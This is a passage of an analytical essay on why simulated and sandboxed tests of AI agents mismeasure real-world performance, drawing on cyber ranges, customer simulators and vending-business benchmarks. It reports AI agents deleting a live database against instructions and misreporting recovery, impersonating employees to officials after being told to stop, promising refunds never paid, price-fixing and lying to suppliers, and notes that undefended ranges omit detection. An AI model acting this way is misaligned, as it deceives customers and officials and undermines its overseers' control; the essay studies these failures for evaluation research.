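M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The overall index combines the average score for each of the four kinds of behavior with two further measures. One is how closely the agent's success rates with simulators matched its success rates with people, and the other is how closely the simulators' ratings of the agent matched human ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models that were better at other tasks were not reliably better at imitating customers, and four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles also scored below the human groups.

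Even the success rate with people is questionable, because the program that checks for success often disagrees with human judgment. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and they judged 33% of the program's successes to be failures or only partly successful. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, so an agent can match the expected database without helping anyone.

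### Opposite errors on hard and easy tasks

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in τ-bench retail tasks. The 9-point spread between simulators mentioned earlier comes from a separate part of the study, in which GPT-4o was always the agent. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

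The comparison with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent never completed in five simulated runs to tasks that it always completed. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

These errors partly cancel out. The simulated success rates averaged 50% across the six levels, about 5 points above the 45.2% measured with the American participants, but the typical gap at a given level was about 15 points. An accurate overall score can therefore hide large errors about which tasks an agent can do.

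Some of this pattern may be due to chance, because Seshadri's group sorted the tasks using only five runs each. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row, so some "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could also have a large effect.

The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because everyone's tasks came from the same set of 18. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with White American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The typical gap between simulated and real results was also larger for the AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Among participants over 55, the success rates were 52.1% for the Standard American English speakers and 33.4%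 for the AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulators to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the failures with people. The customer was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, often because of a misunderstanding or an instruction the customer only partly followed. A developer who studies only simulated failures may therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping it recover from confusing requests.

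### Vague, impatient and absent customers

A real customer may write only that she wants to return "the blue one", so the agent has to find out which order she means and should probably confirm the item before sending a refund. A simulated user who opens with a name, email address and order number makes both steps unnecessary. An agent that guesses instead of asking will therefore do well in the simulation even though it would do badly with the real customer.

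An agent's best strategy depends on how patient the customer is. Asking six careful questions has no downside if the customer always answers politely, but a real person may complain at the third. Impatience also makes the earlier refund case harder. The refund took 210 seconds to appear in the records, and a simulated customer will usually wait that long because nothing makes the delay unpleasant. A person may demand an answer after one minute, which pressures the agent to send the refund again or promise something it hasn't verified.

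Customers can also leave halfway through. If an agent cancels an order before confirming the replacement and the customer then closes the chat, she has neither the original order nor the replacement. An agent can avoid this by confirming everything first, but doing so makes little difference in a test where the customer always stays. Neither study set out to measure how often people give up. Their participants were also paid to play a role, so they were probably more patient than someone whose own parcel had disappeared.

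Telling a simulator to act more human doesn't reliably fix these problems. When Zhou's group wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings, some of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri's group tried a narrower change, asking simulators to be less polite, and this reduced the error for some of the groups the simulators had represented worst.

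### Where simulation is the better tool

Simulation still has large practical advantages. Iannillo's group completed 1,350 runs with about 58 hours of agent time, and Li's study covers 25,930 runs. Finding a person to play the customer in each run would have taken far longer and cost much more. It would also be irresponsible to let agents make thousands of duplicate charges to real customers in order to measure how often this happens.

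Researchers can also use a simulation to answer questions that they couldn't answer with a real service. Li gave every model the same fault on the same request, then checked the hidden ledger to see what had happened. A real payment company would not arrange for a request to stall for exactly 90 seconds, and its public records might mislead the researcher as much as they misled the agent. Mazumder and Lia's recordings similarly let a developer repeat the same failure after fixing an agent, to see whether the fix works.

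Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. Comparing the rankings would provide missing evidence. Both user studies relied mainly on a single agent, so they show that tests with simulated customers can mismeasure its success rate, but not how often such tests would lead a developer to choose the wrong agent.

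## Free retries, missing penalties and reversible damage

If an agent resends a refund too soon, a real shop may lose $40. In a sandbox, a careless attempt usually wastes only time, so the agent can keep trying until something works. The lack of a penalty favors agents that guess and retry over agents that check first, and can make the worse agent look like the better one.

### Five quick tries or one careful one

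Suppose a shop's checkout page breaks and an agent can try to fix it in two ways. A quick change works 30% of the time. Reading the code first works 75% of the time but takes as long as five quick changes. If failed changes do no harm and every try has the same chance of working, at least one of five quick changes will work 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so the agent does better by guessing.

Now suppose that each failed change has a 20% chance of ending the run, perhaps because it takes the whole shop offline and the owner switches the agent off. The agent gets a second try only if the first one fails (70%) and the failure doesn't end the run (80%), which happens 56% of the time. It gets a third try 0.56² = 31% of the time, and so on. If p is the chance that a try succeeds, d is the chance that a failure ends the run and k is the maximum number of tries, the overall chance of success is

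P = p × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

For five quick changes, this comes to 64%. The careful method makes only one attempt, so it still succeeds 75% of the time and is now the better choice.

A much smaller penalty would also reverse the ranking, since the two methods do equally well when a failure has about an 8% chance of ending the run. Allowing more tries doesn't make up for the risk. At a 20% risk, an agent using the quick method would succeed only 68% of the time even with unlimited tries, whereas with no risk it would almost certainly succeed eventually.

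Real tries are rarely independent. An agent may learn from an error message, which makes the next try more likely to work, or it may repeat the same mistake. Retries can also have almost no consequences in deployment. A coding agent that tests changes on its own copy of a program does no harm when they fail, so a sandbox that allows repeated tries is realistic for that job but misleading if the agent will work directly on the live version.

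### Any success or every success

Evaluators can also build free retries into the score. They run an agent on the same task k times, resetting the environment each time, and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. Researchers write this measure as pass@k. The stricter measure in τ-bench, pass^k, counts a task only if all k runs succeed. For independent runs that each succeed with probability p, the two scores are

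any = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and all = pᵏ

| Success rate per run | Any of 5 runs | All 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 24% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

If a task counts as passed when any attempt succeeds, an agent that fails one customer in four scores almost the same as an agent that fails one in ten. A shop owner would care about that difference in failure rates, because each customer gets only one attempt.

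Reporting both measures also shows how consistent an agent is. An agent that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the others scores 60% on both. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time has the same average success rate, but scores 99% on the first measure and 8% on the second.

Any-try scoring makes sense if failures are harmless and someone can recognize a success. A programmer can generate five fixes, test them all and keep one that works. The measure also suits some questions about dangerous abilities, since an attacker who can fail without consequences needs to succeed only once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow hacking challenges at least once. For a separate set of longer attack scenarios, it reports an average success rate of 59%. The two figures aren't directly comparable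 because both the scoring rules and the tasks differ.

### What a success costs

An agent's success rate also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, reports that larger token budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks. AISI limits each task in its suite of self-contained hacking problems to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

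Models with equal success rates can also differ widely in cost. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. But the median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, tested whether agents can find the cheapest way to complete a task. The agents planned trips with tools that each had a stated price. Some tools combined several steps, at a price slightly above or below that of the separate steps, and the agents had to keep the total cost as low as possible. These are some of the results for five-step tasks:

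| Model | Gave the correct answer | Used the cheapest sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 90.6% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% |

All five models look about equally good when judged only on their answers. GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest route can exceed its rate of correct answers because an agent can take the cheapest route and still answer wrongly. GPT-5 found the cheapest route less than 75% of the time on longer tasks, and only about 35% of the time when prices changed unannounced partway through.

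The second column is a harsh measure, because a sequence that costs slightly more than the cheapest counts as a complete failure. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may plan better. The agents had to minimize their spending but had no fixed budget that could run out.

### Budgets an agent can see

An agent with a fixed budget has no reason to save if it gains nothing from what is left over. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, limited how many times web-search agents could call a search engine and a page reader. In one condition, the agents also saw after each call how many they had used and how many remained. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

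| Calls allowed per tool | Budget shown | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Agents that could see their budget of ten calls per tool spent about 30% more than agents that couldn't, and they answered more questions correctly. Agents that couldn't see their budget left most of it unused when it was large. Raising their limit from 30 calls to 100 added less than half a search per question, because they usually stopped when they judged they had a good enough answer or were stuck.

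Spending more made sense because the score counted only correct answers. Alongside the budget, the display included an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, and the agents received advice at the start on how to act at different budget levels. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a budget from the effect of being encouraged to use it. Across three models and three sets of questions, the display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some of those gains were within the normal variation between runs.

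A shop agent keeps any money it doesn't spend, so it has a reason to save that the search agents lacked. A test of whether agents respond to that reason would have to show every agent the same balance, give no advice about spending, and vary only whether leftover money counts toward the score.

### A simulated company without alarms

Tests of hacking ability often omit the main penalty for a failed attempt, which is getting caught. AISI runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover of a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average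 of 22 steps. The range would therefore count as solved if the score required only one successful attempt, but not if it required all ten to succeed.

The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model received no penalty for actions that would normally trigger a security alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. Both ranges were also undefended, so the higher scores don't show whether the model had become better at avoiding detection.

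Even a small chance of detection at each step could greatly lower the success rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then stopped the attack. The model would complete all 32 undetected only 0.95³² = 19% of the time, so a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall to about 43%. These chances are invented, and a model that knew about the alarms might act more quietly. In a range without alarms, the model has no reason to do so, because caution only uses up tokens.

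AISI had recognized this gap more than a year earlier. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's plans, Ghanem (2025) said that the ability to avoid monitoring was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks. But standard hacking puzzles rarely include good monitoring, and many of the people who could build a realistic defended network are busy protecting real networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders.

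### Ranges with defenses

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target without a defender and none against the most effective defense. In a military scenario, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to zero. In a business scenario, it took over 11 of 13 machines without a defender and 45% fewer with one.

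The defenders also strengthened the machines' security, so these figures combine the effects of better protection and of detection and response. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied some of the networks. One result suggests that detection alone does little to prevent losses. In the business scenario, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it made serious mistakes in responding and lost 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

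*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents could keep their access to a system after breaking in, using the same 128 tasks with built-in defenses on and off. Every agent did substantially worse with the defenses on. The agents often mistook a deliberate block for an ordinary error and then stopped making progress by trial and error. The defenses made the tasks harder, but each agent had three tries at every task and needed to succeed only once, so a failed try carried no penalty if another try succeeded.

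The same is true of Zero Energy, the network that both Astra models broke into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and a setup mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI intended.

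Zero Energy ran automated protection software but had no security team to respond to an intrusion. Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A security team might have noticed experiments that lasted that long. The results are good evidence that these models can get past stronger controls, but they don't show whether they could do so unnoticed.

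### Damage that outlasts the run

A failure can do lasting damage even if the agent is allowed to continue. In the checkout example, when failures carry no penalty, 100 runs of the quick method produce about 83 repaired pages and 194 failed changes. The same number of runs of the careful method produces 75 repaired pages and 25 failed changes. If a repair is worth $100, the careful method is better when each failed change does more than about $5 of lasting damage, for instance by losing an order. A sandbox that resets between runs and scores only whether the page works at the end doesn't count this damage.

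Resets also hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of permanently deleting a shop's order records. In one-day tests, it avoids this 99% of the time, which looks like a good score. Over a year in a real shop, the chance that the records survive is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3%.

Filtering offers less protection against an agent than against a chatbot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can remove a harmful sentence but can't undo a deleted file, a sent email or a completed payment. The effects of tests aren't always reversible either. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI temporarily paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of them.

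*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, including before irreversible actions. In one task, the instructions begin with archiving a single file and end with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was permanent. The model did follow its instructions, and an agent that questions every request would be tiresome to use, but asking before a permanent deletion takes the user only a few seconds and could prevent the loss of years of work.

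In another task, an agent tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A test that checked only the final balance would mark this run as safe, so a useful score has to count the attempt as well as the result. These cases show how such failures happen, but not how common they are.

A similar failure happened in ordinary use in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database, despite his instructions to make no changes. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin found that he could restore it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

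Replit's solution makes deployment more like a sandbox. An agent working on a separate copy can fail repeatedly without harming customers, so a test with free retries becomes a better guide to its performance. The approach works for databases and code, but not for emails that customers have already read.

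## Simulated businesses and real shops

A real shop can't restore its reputation from a backup either. Customers who feel cheated may stop buying and warn their colleagues, and the shop loses sales for as long as they remember. Andon Labs has agents run both a simulated vending business and real shops, so its results come close to a comparison of the same job with and without real costs. The comparison is messy because the models, tools and instructions also changed from one shop to the next.

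### What the simulation charges for

The $2 daily fee in *Vending-Bench 2* is a weak constraint. It adds up to $730 over the simulated year, more than the $500 the agent starts with, but an agent that never bought or sold anything could pay it for 250 days. A year of fees is less than 5% of GPT-6 Astra's average final balance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

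The fee caused more trouble for the weaker models of 2025. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson describes a run of the original benchmark in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up and declared its business closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 daily fee, and the model reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. Nobody had programmed a reply from the FBI, and the model's messages became more and more frantic.

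The dishonest suppliers that Andon Labs added in version 2 cost newer models far more than the fee does. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the older Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted and finished well ahead.

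Honest suppliers with fixed prices would have hidden both weaknesses, so these frictions may well affect how models rank. They don't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and did better when it reasoned less. *AhaBench* (2026) uses a similar simulation that can run with or without refunds, phishing, machine faults and delayed orders. Running a model both ways shows how much these frictions together reduce its performance, but not how much each one does.

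### The same program with human customers

Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told Latent Space that the company reused almost all of the benchmark's code for Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's office, and replaced the simulated parts, such as sales. The customers were the biggest change, since some of the suppliers were still fake. Anthropic explains that the agent's email tool could not send real emails and that Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

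Unlike the benchmark's simulated customers, Anthropic's employees haggled. Over Slack, they persuaded Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, the agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but brought them back within days. It also made mistakes that didn't come from persuasion, such as passing up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

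Backlund calls humans "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything the agent had encountered in simulation. However, Anthropic writes that its employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so they were not typical of office workers buying snacks.

Trading partners can change an agent's results inside a simulation too. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run farms, roasters and shops that trade with one another. Under identical rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $4,324 as a roaster when copies of itself ran the other firms and $7,920 when Qwen3.8-Flash ran them. Each figure comes from only three runs, but Claude Opus 5.5's income also rose by a similar proportion.

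Project Vend's second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. But many things had changed at once:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- The agent got a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost.
- It could collect payment before placing an order.
- Its prompt required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.
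- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its manager.

Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes. The manager's contribution is doubtful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The customers, who were employees, had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

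Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the same system. The agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism. This suggests that some of the improvement in Anthropic's office came from easier customers, though the reporters tested both the older and the newer setup.

### A store and a café

In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders the store didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

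In a later talk, Petersson said that the store was still doing poorly. People, rather than Luna, made some of the decisions that may have hurt it. For example, according to the Shop! Association, a retail trade group, the founders left off price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna the price of items such as a $28 mug.

The company also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The budget started at over $21,000, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Opening a café is expensive whoever manages it, so the spending alone doesn't show that Mona managed it badly.

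Petersson says the café lost 6,000 (he doesn't name the currency) over a few months under Gemini. Results seemed to improve after Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, but Gemini had managed the opening period, when newspaper coverage made demand erratic, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. The models also made opposite mistakes. Gemini agreed when a customer asked for a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 refused to give anything to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers, which might have been a good deal.

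When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that the current hours were best because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never opened at any other time. Anyone who evaluates an agent using one shop has a similar problem, since the records show only the results of the choices that agent made.

### Why one shop can't give a rate

Mona also emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, Mona did the same thing under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An agent in a real business can therefore deceive real officials, but this case doesn't establish how often other copies of Gemini would do so.

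If an agent gets one chance to misbehave and takes it, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate of misbehavior runs from 2.5% to 100%. Watching the same shop for more days helps less than the same number of independent trials would, because the agent keeps its notes, staff and customers from one day to the next, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

Simulations can be rerun, and the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard averages five runs per model. Five runs are enough to detect a large difference in profit but too few to measure how often a rare kind of misconduct occurs. Andon Labs has begun to copy a real shop's history into a simulation and repeat a single decision many times, which could show how often a model misbehaves at that point.

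Mona's emails are a reason for caution about using the simulation to pick a trustworthy model. Petersson told Latent Space that Gemini and OpenAI models almost never lied or fixed prices in the simulation, and that the problem was really only with Claude. One incident in a café can't overturn that ranking, but it happened even though the model had a good record in the simulation.

The real shops also shield their agents from some consequences of their decisions. Andon Labs formally employs every worker at the café, so nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgment alone. This is a sensible protection for the workers, but it also means that bad management affects the agent less than it would an ordinary employer.

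### What a refund is worth

Refunds are a useful case because the cost is immediate and the benefit is only reputation, meaning future business that depends on how the shop has behaved. Suppose a customer asks for $3.50 back for a faulty snack. Let *q* be the chance that refusing drives her away, *m* the profit she would bring each week, and *n* the number of weeks the shop will stay open. An agent that cares only about profit should pay a refund of *R* dollars when

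R < q × m × n

If she brings in $1 a week and refusing has a 50% chance of losing her, the refund pays for itself after seven weeks.

| Situation | Expected profit from keeping her | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never affect later sales | $0 | Refuse |
| The shop closes in 4 weeks | $2 | Refuse |
| The shop closes in 40 weeks | $20 | Refund |
| Each week there is a 1% chance that the shop closes | About $50 | Refund |

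Word of mouth would raise these figures, especially in an office where everyone reads the same Slack channel.

*Vending-Bench 2* resembles the first row because its sales formula doesn't depend on whether earlier customers got their refunds. In one run that the founders discussed on the Latent Space podcast, Claude Opus 4.6 considered a request for a $3.50 refund. It reasoned that every dollar mattered and that the time spent answering more emails would be worth more than $3.50. It mentioned the risk of bad reviews and promised the customer a refund, but never paid it. One of the hosts pointed out that the simulation had no consequences for the lie, so the model had guessed correctly that it could get away with it.

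Claude Opus 5 was even less generous in July 2026, when Andon Labs tested it in Vending-Bench Arena. In this version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

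GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid about $109 per run in refunds, a small amount compared with the $11,182 that Opus 5 averaged in its record *Vending-Bench* result. The lack of a penalty made refusing refunds slightly profitable, but it didn't lead every model to refuse.

TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that Opus 5 ignored valid complaints but, unlike Opus 4.6, did not make false promises. It also notes an apparent conflict with Anthropic's tests, published five days earlier, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among recent Claude models. Both results can be right, because ignoring an email isn't exactly deception, and an audit made up of separate scenarios doesn't reward a model for saving money all year.

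In Anthropic's real shop, by contrast, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled under Seymour Cash. The shop used Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, not Opus 4.6 or Opus 5, so these increases don't establish that real customers make agents more honest. Sonnet 4.5 had also turned down collusion on ethical grounds in the simulation, where no real customer could benefit. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made its agents act more like a friend than a business.

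Reputation depends on stock as well as refunds. In *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16% of its stock but had empty shelves on a quarter of the days at its locations. People who keep finding an office machine empty may stop checking it, so a simulation that counts only the sales lost that day would underestimate the cost of such cautious stocking.

### Competitors who remember

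The Arena includes one kind of reputation, because the competing agents can remember how others have treated them. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over its six runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 waited a week before saying so, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, looked for such patterns in 2,583 emails that 13 models exchanged in 20 Arena runs. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a false claim. If a competitor had sent an agent a misaligned email among the last five, the odds that the agent's next email to that competitor was also misaligned were 65% higher. The increase was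 42% when each agent was compared only with itself. An agent that mistreats a competitor in the Arena therefore appears to risk retaliation, although cheating a customer has no consequences.

Much of this misconduct may be carelessness. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, often about whether the sender had made a payment. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had read those records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues found explicit bad intent in the reasoning for only 33 of 218 misaligned emails, though they could read only summaries of that reasoning.

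The average rate in the study was 15.2% for Anthropic's models, 11.9% for Google's and 11.2% for OpenAI's, and individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. These figures also cast some doubt on the view of Petersson, a co-author of the study, that the problem is really only Claude. However, he was talking mainly about deliberate lies and price cartels, while the study's definition also covers honest mistakes.

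### A year with a known end

A shop's reputation loses value as a known closing date approaches. In the refund example, a profit-seeking agent should start refusing refunds about seven weeks before the end. Economists call this an end-of-run or end-game effect, and a benchmark with a fixed length creates one even if its designers don't want it.

The scoring rule can also make a simulated business differ from a real one. The original *Vending-Bench* counted cash plus the value of unsold goods, according to The Decoder, but version 2 counts only the bank balance. Unsold stock is therefore worth nothing after the last day, so an agent should stop restocking as the end approaches and let the machine run down. The owner of a continuing business would want to keep it stocked. Agents do at least write plans for the end. Opus 4.8, for example, kept strategy notes with names such as "endgame_plan".

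Misconduct fell over the simulated year, although Li and colleagues had expected it to rise toward the end. The odds that an email was misaligned dropped by about 10% every 30 simulated days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level after a year. The decline also appeared within individual agents, so bankruptcies among the worst-behaved agents can't fully explain it.

This is good evidence against a gradual increase in misconduct, but weaker evidence against an end-of-run effect. The researchers fitted a steady trend, which could miss a jump in the final two weeks. They also studied emails between competitors, whereas an agent tempted to refuse a refund late in the run would be dealing with a customer.

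A designer can remove the known end by giving each run a small daily chance of stopping. In the last row of the refund table, which uses this method, an agent always expects about 99 more weeks, so refunding is as profitable in week 200 as in week 1. Scoring the average balance over the whole year, which *AhaBench* reports alongside final profit, would make the agent start refusing refunds 14 weeks before the end instead of seven, because the $3.50 lowers the balance at once while the benefit builds up slowly.

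Models can forgo short-term profit when a simulation rewards it. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a company that needs heavy early spending. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days and ended at $12.6 million. This was one unusually good run, but it suggests that agents don't refuse refunds simply because they can't plan ahead.

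The San Francisco store has a much longer horizon than any of these simulations. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after opening, the store's agent observed that novelty brings customers in once and the store needs quality to bring them back. This is the right lesson about reputation, but it is harder to act on than to state.

### Penalties an agent imagines

Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models. Those models had lied and tried to control competitors, but Andon Labs found neither behavior in Opus 4.8. It did find price-fixing, though less than before. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning seemed to reflect fear of punishment more than concern about right and wrong. For example, it turned down one proposal to raise prices together because this was "risky and probably against the rules".

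Elsewhere, it noted that agents had a tool for reporting unfair behavior and considered whether anyone would report it for collusion. It concluded that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, agreed to a competitor's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

A penalty that an agent expects can deter it, even if the simulation never imposes one. In the July test of Opus 5, every complaint to management received the same automatic reply, saying that someone "may or may not" act on it, and nobody ever did. An agent could have learned by testing the system that it had no reason to fear management.

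*Business Arena* (2026) fines agents that trade without required approvals an average of about $2,280 in simulated money per violation. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 fined violations per run and paid $51,750, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 and paid $39,650.

The contrast with Fable 5's conduct in *Vending-Bench* suggests that a clear rule with a fine can make a capable model comply. But the experiment has no version without fines, and getting an approval differs from refusing to join a cartel. The two weaker models kept breaking the rules while losing money, so a simulated loss does little to change the behavior of an agent that can't keep track of what it must do.

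### Lies, cartels and insurance fraud

Agents may also refuse refunds because they know they are in a simulation. According to Petersson, Fable 5 thought it could skip a refund for a defective item because its customers were simulated, and Petersson finds this reasoning "fair enough".

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. This suggests that it didn't believe nothing in the simulation mattered, since it should then have been willing to do anything profitable. But it lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and in a separate set of business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, it first called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

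Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action rather than how much harm it would do. Outright fraud is easier to spot than a quiet agreement on prices. A simpler possibility is that the model has learned to refuse insurance fraud because it is a familiar crime, while a bluff about another supplier's price looks like ordinary haggling. The refusals are consistent with both explanations, and neither depends on whether the model thinks its customers are real. Experiments that directly tell a model whether its situation is real are a better test of whether that belief matters.

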